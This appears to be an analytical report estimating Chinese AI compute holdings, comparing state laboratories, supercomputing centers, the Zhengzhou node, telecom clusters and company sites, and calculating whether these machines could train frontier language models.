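scaleFabric is the network that connects the cabinets. It supports RDMA, or remote direct memory access, which lets one computer's network card read or write another computer's memory without involving the processors on either side. Skipping the processors saves time on every message. The best-known network of this kind, InfiniBand, comes mainly from Nvidia, so a Chinese alternative matters to any organization that can't buy American equipment. Sugon says that it designed scaleFabric's network cards and switch chips itself and that the network costs 30 percent less.

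Each scaleFabric link carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes. This speed matters when copies of a model combine their updates. PanGu-α's came to about 414GB per step, spread over 128 chips, so each chip held 3.2GB. A common method of combining updates makes each chip send about twice its share. At 50GB per second, this would take

$$\frac{2 \times 3.2\ \text{GB}}{50\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.13\ \text{seconds}$$

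compared with 33 seconds over a 100-gigabit line between two cities. The example assumes that every chip has its own link and that no part of the network is congested.

Delay also matters because many exchanges consist of small messages that have to wait for one another. 中国证券报's report on a visit to the node, *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (2026), gives scaleFabric's end-to-end delay as 0.9 microseconds. At that delay, passing a message twice around a ring of 100,000 cards would take almost 200,000 hops and 0.18 seconds. With the cards arranged as a tree, the same exchange would take about 34 hops and 31 microseconds. So on a machine of this size, the software has to choose good routes even when every link is fast.

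The third advantage is the number of cards that one network can address. InfiniBand normally gives each endpoint a 16-bit address and reserves a quarter of the addresses for group messages, which leaves about 49,000. Sugon says scaleFabric supports 2.33 times as many as traditional InfiniBand, or about 115,000. Larger InfiniBand systems have to join several networks together.

These figures describe scaleFabric's best-case performance. Sugon hasn't published the speed of a large training run on all the cards. If CNIS is part of the node, the best available evidence is the 36 percent of FP32 peak that Zhou and colleagues reached there. That is a good result for a single job on about 45,000 cards, but training a language model involves a different pattern of data exchange.

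### Scientific work

The node's main stated purpose is "AI for science", the use of AI models in fields such as drug discovery, materials and clean energy. Ma called the 60,000-card version the largest facility in China dedicated to this work.

The accelerator suits this purpose. Sugon's senior vice president Li Bin told 人民日报 that it handles both conventional simulation and neural networks, at precisions from 64 bits down to 8 or fewer. Researchers can therefore combine the two without moving data to a separate AI system like Tianjin's. However, its FP64 circuits take up chip space that a pure AI accelerator could use for low-precision arithmetic.

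By July, Sugon and its partners had adapted more than 300 applications to the machine, and over 70 of them could use 10,000 cards at once. Sugon's examples include protein folding, molecular dynamics with a trillion atoms and turbulence on a grid of 100 trillion cells. In October the company presented ten research projects, in fields from crop breeding to commercial spaceflight. The announcements contain few figures for speed or efficiency, so this work is hard to compare with the simulations on LineShine.

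Most jobs are much smaller. 人民日报 reported that the 8000 was fully loaded in its first week and handled an average of more than 150,000 jobs a day. If all 100,000 cards were available, the average job used at most

$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{cards} \times 24\ \text{hours}}{150{,}000\ \text{jobs}} = 16\ \text{card-hours}$$

which is two hours on an eight-card server. The free packages may have contributed to the load, since 12,000 new users spending theirs on the same day would fill the machine. Full occupancy in the first week is therefore weak evidence of lasting, paid demand.

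### Large-model training

Training large language models is a secondary but explicit purpose. In February the node's backers started a joint program with model developers. Global Times' *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026) also lists training and using language models among the 8000's applications.

In July Li Bin told China Securities Journal that leading Chinese model companies had completed full pretraining runs on the system at the 10,000-card scale. The runs included a language model and a world model, which learns to predict how an environment will change. He didn't name the companies or the models, so nobody can check how large the runs were or how good the models are. The claim is plausible, since one scaleX cluster at 40 percent utilization could do the arithmetic needed to train Alibaba's Qwen3 in about four weeks.

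Li also said that, regrettably, no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. He cited engineering problems and said a model's performance would be hard to improve even with that many cards. His admission is more credible than most claims about the machine because it goes against his company's interest.

More than 20 applications have reportedly run on the full system, but they were probably mostly simulations, which are easier to spread over many cards than language-model training is. In language-model training, using ten times as many cards usually means processing about ten times as much text before each update. Beyond a certain point, the extra text improves each update only slightly, so the additional cards do little to speed up learning.

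Sugon has tried to make it easier to move to its chips. It says its software covers more than 99 percent of the basic operations in Nvidia's CUDA and that it has adapted more than 400 models. With coverage that high, existing code will probably run, but it may run slowly. Zhou and colleagues still had to optimize their code on CNIS.

The machine may be more useful for running models than for training them. Li estimated that if Sugon devoted all of it to inference, it could handle 5 to 10 percent of China's token demand. Demand was 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, so that share would be 7 to 14 trillion a day, or roughly 800 to 1,600 tokens per second for each card. A card can reach such speeds when it serves many users at once, especially if many of the tokens are input rather than output.

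Sugon has agreed to develop and build a second 100,000-card system with a Beijing institute for AI in science (北京科学智能研究院). It remains planned capacity.

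## How the holdings compare with company fleets

China's state laboratories and national supercomputing centers together have about 33,000 to 42,000 H100e running or installed, roughly as much as one large Alibaba data center. Adding the Zhengzhou node, which belongs to neither group, would bring the total to 82,000 to 91,000 H100e, about as much as a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has.

### The machines in one table

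The table compares peak speeds at 16 bits.

| Machine | Owner or operator | Status in late 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Running | 1,060 |
| Cloud Brain III, first part | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Trial operation | 10,100 |
| Zhejiang cluster | Zhejiang Lab led construction; owner unclear | Installed | 2,600–11,100 |
| Two A100 clusters | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Running in 2023 | 1,480 |
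| LineShine | Shenzhen center | Running | 11,100 |
| New-generation Sunway | Probably Wuxi center | Running | 5,700 |
| AI system beside Tianhe-3 | Tianjin center | Running | About 1,000 |
| **Laboratories and centers** | | **Running or installed** | **33,000–42,000** |
| Zhengzhou node | State-backed; owner unclear | Installed, at least 60,000 of about 100,000 cards running | 49,400 |
| **Total with Zhengzhou** | | **Running or installed** | **82,000–91,000** |
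| Cloud Brain III, remainder | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Planned | 6,100 |
| Sugon's second 100,000-card system | With a Beijing institute | Planned | About 49,000, if it uses the same cards |
| Wuxi supernode system | Wuxi center | Planned | Unknown |

The subtotal for laboratories and centers excludes Tianhe Xingyi, whose speed is only rumored, and Tianhe-3 and BAAI's Jiuding platform, whose 16-bit speeds are unpublished. If Xingyi and Tianhe-3 each had 8,300 H100e, the figure rumored for Xingyi, the subtotal would rise to between 50,000 and 58,000 H100e.

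LineShine and the new Sunway are scientific machines, and they account for 40 to 50 percent of the subtotal. Without them, the laboratories and centers have only 16,000 to 25,000 H100e. Cloud Brain III is the largest AI machine that clearly belongs to one of these laboratories or centers.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Published H100e estimates for Chinese companies mostly cover single sites. One of the most detailed is Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100e. Compared with the running part of Cloud Brain III, that is

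$$\frac{81{,}000\ \text{H100e}}{10{,}100\ \text{H100e}} \approx 8$$

times as much. Epoch AI converts at 8 bits rather than 16, but for Huawei's Ascends both methods give the same result. If Peng Cheng Laboratory's 10,000P turned out to be an 8-bit figure, the Huawei site would be about sixteen times as large.

Huawei's first building at the site had about 19,000 H100e by June 2025, and a second brought the total to 41,000 in May 2026. A third was running by August and added another 40,000. That addition was about four times the running part of Cloud Brain III, which began trial operation two months later. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to raise the total to 104,000 in late December 2026 and a fifth to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. The fifth is under construction and counts as planned capacity.

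Outsiders can't see the chips, so Epoch AI works from satellite images. It first checks whether the cooling fans are turning. An imaging satellite typically records each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan leaves colored traces. Epoch AI then estimates from the cooling equipment how much electricity the computers can use, which is 170 megawatts in this case. It uses company statements and the likely mix of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs to help convert that into compute.

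The weakest step is estimating how full the buildings are. For the planned fifth building, for example, Epoch AI multiplies a reported capacity of 100,000 cards by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. The site's total could plausibly be off by a quarter or more, but probably not by enough to close an eightfold gap.

Horinger probably serves many kinds of users, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, though Huawei's documents mention supernode servers designed mainly for training and running large models. They put Horinger at about 7 percent of the size of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, at least 12 times as much as all the running and installed machines in the table combined.

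### ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, may own the chips at a larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus run by the data center company VNET in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100e, all from Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips but labels both "speculative".

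The estimate implies about 160,000 910C chips, a quarter of the 650,000 that ChinaTalk counts in the whole country. One buyer could have obtained that many, but it would have needed a very large share of Huawei's output in the second half of 2025, when most of the buildings opened. Because the estimate depends on power and cooling, it would be too high if some buildings were partly empty or were used for other work.

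Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, a county northwest of Beijing, has 32,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). It uses Nvidia's H20, which counts as 0.15 H100e, so it must contain around 213,000 cards. The site cost about $6.4 billion, the same as Horinger, but has 40 percent as many H100e. But the H20 has fast memory, so Zhangbei is more useful for running trained models than its H100e figure suggests.

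Tencent's and Baidu's holdings are harder to measure. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tencent and ByteDance each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. If all were H20s, each company would have gained about 34,000 H100e that year, close to the low estimate for all the laboratories and centers. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* reports that Baidu is building AI clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs across the country and that Tencent is also building clusters.

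| Company | Published estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 123,000 H100e running; 388,000 projected for late 2027 | Ulanqab site only; ownership speculative |
| Huawei | 81,000 H100e running; 141,000 projected for early 2028 | Horinger site only |
| Alibaba | 32,000 H100e running | Zhangbei site only |
| Tencent | About 230,000 Nvidia chips | Orders in 2024 only |
| Baidu | Tens of thousands of GPUs | Clusters nationwide; no H100e estimate |

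None of these figures is a fleet total, and Epoch AI gives no ranges for the three sites. The figures are useful as rough minimums, except for ByteDance's, which could fall to zero if the Ulanqab chips belong to someone else.

ByteDance's full fleet is almost certainly much larger. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that one Chinese internet company leases a fifth of the country's data center capacity of over 24 gigawatts. That share is almost 5 gigawatts, nearly thirty times the power supply for computing at Horinger. The tenant is probably ByteDance, since the paper describes the largest tenant as a company that doesn't file annual reports with the US regulator. Much of the leased space must hold ordinary servers for video and other services, so its capacity can't be converted into H100e.

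Even the total for data centers is disputed. Everlyn and colleagues found published estimates that differ by a factor of 15. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026), for example, gives 40 gigawatts instead of 24.

Companies can also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers have remote access to about 1.03 million H100e in foreign data centers, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty in that estimate is a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Laboratories on the US Entity List probably find it harder to rent from American cloud providers, so Chinese companies may lead the state laboratories by even more in usable compute than in chips held in China.

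The planned expansions would widen the gap. Ulanqab would gain 265,000 H100e by late 2027 and Horinger 60,000 by early 2028, whereas the rest of Cloud Brain III would add about 6,000. Sugon's second large system is the only known state-linked plan of a similar size.

### How much compute China has

The most useful estimate of China's total AI compute comes from research on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. It says this would be roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million H100e.

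The same report allows a slightly more precise calculation. Known allegations of smuggling cover nearly 300,000 H100e, which Epoch AI equates to about a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made itself. Adding the estimate for all smuggled chips gives

$$\frac{300{,}000}{1/4} + 660{,}000 = 1{,}860{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

The total could be anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100e, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Chips acquired legally or made in China account for 1.2 million, and Epoch AI's 90 percent range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

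ChinaTalk reached a result similar to Epoch AI's by adding up chips from each source. It counts about 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of Chinese-made chips, for a total of 1.8 million inside the country. The two estimates are only partly independent, because ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data for several of its chip counts and both based their smuggling estimates partly on the same earlier model from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

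ChinaTalk's headline figure is 2.8 million, because it adds the compute that Chinese customers rent abroad. A second ChinaTalk article also arrived at 2.8 million by working backward from demand. It estimated the chips needed for chatbots, business software, surveillance, training and other uses at 558,000 H100e, and then assumed that only 20 percent of the country's whole stock was at work at any time:

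$$\frac{558{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2{,}800{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

The answer would be 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent. The 20 percent figure is largely a guess based on conversations with people in the field, so the second article only weakly supports the first.

| Estimate | Date | H100e | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, legal and Chinese-made chips | End of 2025 | About 1.2 million | Excludes smuggled and rented chips |
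| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | About 1.9–2.0 million | Excludes chips rented abroad |
| ChinaTalk, chips in China | Early 2026 | 1.8 million | Excludes chips rented abroad |
| ChinaTalk, all access | Early 2026 | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | Includes chips rented abroad |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | Early 2026 | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6 million) | All Chinese use |

Lower figures for China's share of world compute are mostly consistent with these totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025, or about one million of 20 million H100 equivalents. The count covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggled ones. Google alone owned about five million by the same estimates.

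Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes later research, based on customs records, that found about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China. Ten percent of 20 million would again be two million, although the customs research covers a longer period.

### The industry ministry's figure

In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put China's AI compute at 1,882 EFLOPS. At 16-bit precision, this converts to 1.9 million H100e, almost exactly the total implied by Epoch AI's research. The match is partly a coincidence, which is a reason not to calculate the state's share from the official figure.

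The two totals cover different chips. Epoch AI counts leading data center accelerators by type. The ministry presumably adds up the speeds that operators report, so its total could be inflated by older and smaller cards. It could also miss smuggled chips, which their owners have good reasons not to report.

Official statistics also usually list general computing, AI computing and supercomputing separately. If LineShine and the new Sunway fall under supercomputing, the ministry's AI total doesn't include them, so their speeds can't be expressed as a share of it. The Zhengzhou node could be in either category because it consists of AI accelerators but belongs to a "supercomputing" network.

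The precision of the ministry's figure is also uncertain. It is probably a 16-bit figure, because it falls between the 1,590 EFLOPS that the National Data Administration gave for the end of 2025 and the 2,185 EFLOPS at 16 bits reported for June 2026. But if some operators reported 8-bit speeds, their part of the total would be twice as large as it should be.

The speed of the increase is another reason for caution. The official total grew by 595 EFLOPS, or about 600,000 H100e, from December to June. By ChinaTalk's count, all the AI chips that Chinese companies had sold up to early 2026 came to 904,000 H100e. China's chip production grew in 2026, and large sites such as Horinger expanded, but some of the increase may reflect more complete reporting.

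An official total can also include idle machines. This matters less for a comparison of hardware, since Epoch AI's totals include idle chips too.

### The holdings' share of the total

If China's AI compute totals two million H100e, the running part of Cloud Brain III accounts for about 0.5 percent of it, and all the laboratories and centers together for around 2 percent. The Zhengzhou node alone would add almost 2.5 percentage points.

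This comparison mixes dates. The two million figure is for the end of 2025, but Cloud Brain III and the Zhengzhou node began operating in 2026, and company fleets also grew that year. Applying the official growth rate of 37 percent between December and June gives a rough national total of 2.75 million H100e in mid-2026. That rate is probably more reliable than the official total, provided officials counted the same way in both months.

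| Machines counted | H100e | Share of 2.0 million (end of 2025) | Share of 2.75 million (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain III, running part | 10,100 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| All laboratories and centers | 33,000–42,000 | 1.7–2.1% | 1.2–1.5% |
| With Zhengzhou, cautious minimum | 48,000–57,000 | 2.4–2.8% | 1.8–2.1% |
| With Zhengzhou, best estimate | 82,000–91,000 | 4.1–4.5% | 3.0–3.3% |

The last column is probably more accurate, and the shares in late 2026 may be even lower because company sites kept growing after June. Uncertainty about smuggling affects the shares more than the date does. Using the best estimate for Zhengzhou, the total is about 3 percent of 2.8 million H100e but 6 percent of 1.5 million.

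ChinaTalk's data offer some support for the cautious minimum of about 15,000 H100e for Zhengzhou. ChinaTalk counts 160,000 accelerators from Hygon, the likely supplier of Zhengzhou's chips, as 26,560 H100e, or about a sixth of an H100 each. At that rate, 100,000 cards would equal 16,600 H100e instead of 49,400.

The higher figure is still more likely, given the speed of the accelerators in CNIS. ChinaTalk's average probably reflects an older Hygon model. But if the best estimate is right, this site alone has almost twice the compute of all the Hygon accelerators ChinaTalk counted, so Hygon must have delivered many faster chips in 2026.

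Changing the precision has a smaller effect. At 8 bits, LineShine would count as 20,000 to 22,000 H100e. The new Sunway has no known 8-bit mode, and in such cases Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit speed, which would reduce the Sunway to about 2,900 H100e. The laboratories and centers would then have 39,000 to 50,000 H100e, or 2.0 to 2.5 percent of two million.

The holdings look larger relative to the compute that China sets aside for training. ChinaTalk estimates that compute at 128,000 H100e nationwide, including an allowance for five state and military-related developers. It starts from DeepSeek's published figures for one training run, adjusts them upward and extends them to other developers, which gives 298 million H100e-hours a year. It then divides that total by 2,336 hours per chip, assuming that a training cluster is active for four months a year at 80 percent utilization.

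The running part of Cloud Brain III would equal 8 percent of such a pool, and the complete Zhengzhou node 39 percent. But this estimate of the pool may be much too low. The Ulanqab campus alone has nearly as much compute, and VNET says it is oriented toward large language models and can handle training. A cluster used for training all year would also do three times as much work as ChinaTalk assumes.

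### Telecom and city clusters

Most state-owned AI compute is outside the laboratories and supercomputing centers. Shenzhen's 14,000P cluster has about 14,200 H100e, 40 percent more than the running part of Cloud Brain III in the same city. Beijing's public AI platform passed 10,000P in 2025, which is about 10,100 H100e. China Telecom reportedly has another 9,000P, or 9,100 H100e, in Shaoguan, in northern Guangdong.

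These three add up to 33,000P. If all the figures are 16-bit speeds, that is about 33,400 H100e, as much as the low estimate for all the laboratories and centers combined. China Unicom's data center in Henan, with over 20 EFLOPS, could add another 20,000 H100e.

Part of the Shaoguan capacity may come from a joint project with Alibaba. According to Capital Brief's *Alibaba and China Telecom launch 10,000-chip AI data centre using own chips*, Alibaba supplies 10,000 of its Zhenwu accelerators to a facility that China Telecom owns and operates. ChinaTalk counts Alibaba's chips at an average of 0.15 H100e each, so 10,000 of them would provide 1,500 H100e, a sixth of the reported 9,000P. Either the Zhenwu chips are much faster than that average or most of Shaoguan's compute comes from other hardware.

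The telecom operators' national totals are larger still. China Telecom reported having 35 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2024, China Mobile about 29 and China Unicom 17. At 16-bit precision, their combined 81 EFLOPS is about 82,000 H100e. The operators have expanded since then, so they probably own considerably more AI compute than the laboratories, the supercomputing centers and the Zhengzhou node together.

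The machines in the first table, the telecom operators' 2024 totals, and the Shenzhen and Beijing clusters add up to roughly 190,000 H100e. This sum doesn't count Shaoguan and the Henan data center separately, because the operators' totals may already include them. It is a low estimate because it leaves out the operators' recent growth and other cities' AI computing centers. Even so, the laboratories and national centers hold only about a fifth of the total.

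City and telecom clusters rent to many customers, so their size doesn't show how much compute any state institution can use for its own models. A laboratory could rent from them, but so could Alibaba or a start-up. Peng Cheng Laboratory is in the same city as Shenzhen's cluster, but that doesn't mean the cluster's compute is set aside for the laboratory.

### The $295 billion plan

The government also intends to build much more. According to Raymond, the National Development and Reform Commission has a plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in a nationwide AI computing network between 2026 and 2030. As of June 2026, this was an investment target. The sites, the schedule and how the state and companies would split the cost don't appear to be public, so none of the money can yet be counted as compute.

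The sum averages 400 billion yuan a year, which is large even by the standards of Chinese internet companies. Alibaba expects to invest more than 380 billion yuan over three years, Yicai Global reports, or about 127 billion a year. The two budgets could overlap if the national plan includes private investment.

Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e works out to about $79,000 per H100e, including the buildings and power equipment. At that price, the plan's $295 billion would buy about 3.7 million H100e, nearly twice China's stock at the end of 2025. The real amount could be lower if much of the money goes to networks and power lines, or higher if chips become cheaper. A national network would also suit telecom operators and shared clusters better than individual laboratories, so Cloud Brain III's successors may receive only a small part of the money.

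### Public and private ownership

The small share held by China's laboratories fits a worldwide trend. Epoch AI found that private companies' share of global AI computing capacity grew from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold because companies had a commercial reason to build faster.

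These shares don't give the split within China. They come from the research for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which collected public information on more than 500 machines, and Chinese owners often publish little. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries. It treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left out China's planned clusters because too little was known about them. State laboratories announce their machines more readily than ByteDance does, so a count based on announcements could also overstate the public sector's share of China's AI compute.

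The distinction between public and private is also less clear in China than in the United States. China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom are listed on stock exchanges, but the central government controls all three. Counting them as private would move about 82,000 H100e, based on their 2024 figures, from the public total to the private one. Epoch AI avoids the problem by putting all buyers in mainland China into one category, which it says doesn't imply government ownership.

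Other companies have smaller state shareholders. Sugon's largest shareholder, for example, is a state research institute. VNET signed the agreement for the Ulanqab campus with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, a state-controlled investor that bought a large stake in VNET in 2023. If ByteDance, a private company, does own the chips there, they are running in buildings owned by a partly state-owned company.

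In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on the board. The seat gives the government some influence over the company, probably more than a 1 percent stake normally would. The stake doesn't make ByteDance's accelerators state property, and there is no public evidence that the fund decides how the company uses them.

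## What the machines were built for, and whether they could train a frontier model

Training a frontier model takes one suitable machine for a few months, so a developer doesn't need a large share of a country's compute. On paper, the part of Cloud Brain III that is running could, in under three months, do the arithmetic for the largest Chinese training runs that have public estimates, and the Zhengzhou node could do considerably more. But there is no public evidence that anyone has trained a leading model on either, and most of the state's machines mainly serve other purposes.

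The threshold for a frontier training run changes every year, and in 2026 it is lower in China than worldwide. The leading Chinese models took about 10²⁵ operations to train. Worldwide, a common threshold is 10²⁶, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) warns that a fixed number becomes misleading as methods improve. Epoch AI instead counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

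### The training formula

The amount of computation that a machine can put into one model is

$$\text{training compute} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{time}$$

The running part of Cloud Brain III has a peak of 10,000P, or 10¹⁹ operations per second. Ninety days have about 7.8 million seconds. At 35 percent utilization, the machine could therefore perform

$$10^{19} \times 0.35 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

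The 35 percent figure is realistic for a well-run cluster of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s in about 54 days, which works out to 35 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, although the company did much of the computation in 8 bits. For Huawei's chips, 35 percent is near the top of what teams have reported. Huawei reached about 30 percent when it trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascends, according to Cunningham. At 30 percent, Cloud Brain III's total would fall to 2.3 × 10²⁵.

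### The compute behind leading models

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per token. The last column of the table shows how long each model's training would take on 10,000P of compute at 35 percent utilization.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations (10²⁴) | Days on 10,000P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 | 11 |
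| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | Over 32 trillion | At least 9.4 | 31 |
| Meituan's LongCat 2.0 (2026) | About 48 billion | Over 35 trillion | 10 | 33 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | Undisclosed; 35 trillion assumed | 22–24 | 72–79 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | At most 100 | At most 331 |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 500 | 1,650 |

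The estimate for V4-Pro combines the parameter count on NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page with DeepSeek's description of its training text. The estimate for Kimi K3 is much less certain because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used. Cunningham assumed the same amount as LongCat, 35 trillion tokens, and estimated 24 × 10²⁴ operations. The simple formula gives 22 × 10²⁴ for the same inputs. If Moonshot used twice as much text, both figures would double.

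*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) summarizes the statements by Anthropic that the figure for Claude is based on. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, and many used considerably less, though the largest may have used more. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the largest runs of 2026 could be larger still.

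American developers have the machines for larger training runs. Colossus 2, at about 1.2 million H100e, could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 35 percent utilization, almost 120 times as many as the running part of Cloud Brain III. By that standard, none of China's state machines is close to the frontier. Cloud Brain III compares much better with the compute used to train the leading Chinese models.

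### Cloud Brain II and Zhengzhou

The same calculation for Cloud Brain II, with its peak of 1,049P, gives

$$1.049 \times 10^{18} \times 0.35 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

This is 87 percent of what DeepSeek-V3 needed, so a laboratory machine from 2020 had nearly enough raw speed to train the model that made DeepSeek famous four years later. But the limits of its older chips would have made training much harder. Cloud Brain II would take about two years to do the arithmetic needed to train Kimi K3.

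Zhengzhou needs a range, because both its speed and the number of cards that can work on one model are uncertain.

| Part of the Zhengzhou node | Peak at 16 bits | Utilization | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10,240-card cluster | 5,000P | 35% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 60,000 cards, if Sugon's figure is 8-bit | 15,000P | 20% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| About 100,000 cards | 48,800P | 20% | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |
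| About 100,000 cards | 48,800P | 35% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

The top row is the most relevant today because Sugon has reported completing pretraining runs only at about that scale. A single cluster could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or LongCat in about two months, or four months if the speed Sugon states is for 8-bit arithmetic.

Only the bottom row exceeds 10²⁶ operations. It shows what Zhengzhou might do after several years of software work if no one else used the machine for three months.

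### Losses that the formula leaves out

Utilization tends to fall as a cluster grows. Suppose 10,000 cards spend 20 seconds of each training step on arithmetic and two seconds exchanging results. With 100,000 cards and the same amount of text per step, the arithmetic takes two seconds, but the exchange may still take two. The cards then spend half their time on arithmetic, down from 91 percent. Processing more text per step helps only up to a point.

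At its conference in September 2026, Huawei said that a typical mixture-of-experts model achieves less than 20 percent utilization on 100,000 cards and that its new interconnect raises this to 35 percent, according to 智东西's *通信墙不破，AI Agent算力不立！华为超节点“黑科技”详解* (2026). Huawei sells the interconnect, so it has a reason to make ordinary networks look bad. Still, Sugon's admission that no large model can yet run on all of Zhengzhou's cards suggests that using large numbers of cards together is a real problem.

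Failures reduce the useful time further. Cunningham assumes that a large run on Chinese chips makes progress for between 40 and 75 percent of the elapsed time. For 10,000P at 30 percent utilization, that range gives

$$2.3 \times 10^{25} \times (0.40\ \text{to}\ 0.75) \approx 0.9\ \text{to}\ 1.7 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

in 90 days. This is a more realistic estimate for Cloud Brain III than 2.7 × 10²⁵. It is still enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not for Kimi K3.

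Software can matter as much as the machine's size. The Shenzhen team that adapted DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend chips started with an open-source training setup that ran at only 12 percent of the chips' peak speed. At that rate, Cloud Brain III's 10,000P would do about as much computation in 90 days as a well-tuned machine with a third of its peak speed. Huawei can send engineers to help an important customer, but a laboratory that wants to try unusual model designs has to optimize each one.

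Developers also use compute to test designs and datasets on smaller models before the final run, and to do more training afterward. Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute. By that estimate, a project that ended with a model like Kimi K3 would need at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. This would take Cloud Brain III about 13 months at 35 percent utilization with no other users.

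State machines are also usually shared. With a quarter of Cloud Brain III's running capacity, K3's final training run would take more than ten months instead of 79 days. A company can clear its own cluster for an important run, but a public center would have to turn away scientists to do the same. The government could choose to do that, but the centers have little reason to do it themselves.

### Purpose, capacity and use by machine

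The table compares each machine's capacity with the leading Chinese training runs, which needed about 9 to 24 × 10²⁴ operations. Capacity is the number of operations a machine could perform in 90 days at 35 percent of its 16-bit peak speed, except for LineShine and the new Sunway, where it is based on speeds that teams measured on real AI workloads.

| Machine | Was frontier training a purpose? | Large and suitable enough in 2026? (operations in 90 days, 10²⁴) | Used that way? |
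|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain I | No sign of it | No (0.3) | No |
| Cloud Brain II | Yes, by the standards of 2020 | No (2.9) | Nearly, in 2021; not since |
| Cloud Brain III, running part | Yes, alongside AI for science | Yes on paper, but with little margin (27) | No named model yet |
| Zhejiang cluster | Unclear; the lab focuses on science models | Possibly (7–30) | No known case |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's A100 clusters | Language models, at a smaller scale | No (4) | No |
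| BAAI's Jiuding | AI research | Unknown | No known case |
| Sunway TaihuLight | No; simulation | No (0.3) | No |
| New-generation Sunway | No; simulation | Barely, and poorly suited (8) | Tests with giant models; no confirmed finished one |
| LineShine | Secondary; simulation and AI for science come first | Barely, and poorly suited (12) | No |
| Tianhe-3 and its AI system | No; science | No for the AI system (3); Tianhe-3 unknown | No |
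| Tianhe Xingyi | One of several stated purposes | Unknown | No known case |
| Zhengzhou node | Secondary; AI for science comes first | Yes (14–130) | Reported pretraining runs, but no named models |

Cloud Brain II has the best claim to have served frontier AI, because it supported PanGu-α and part of the work on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, both close in size to the largest models of their time. No other machine in the table has supported a model that close, except perhaps the new Sunway with WuDao 2.0.

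Cloud Brain III is the only current laboratory machine whose stated purpose and size would both allow it to train a leading Chinese model, though its capacity is modest for the job. On Cunningham's assumptions, a training run the size of Kimi K3's would need about 27,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips for 90 days. The running part of Cloud Brain III probably has about half that many 910Cs, which have a similar speed at 16 bits.

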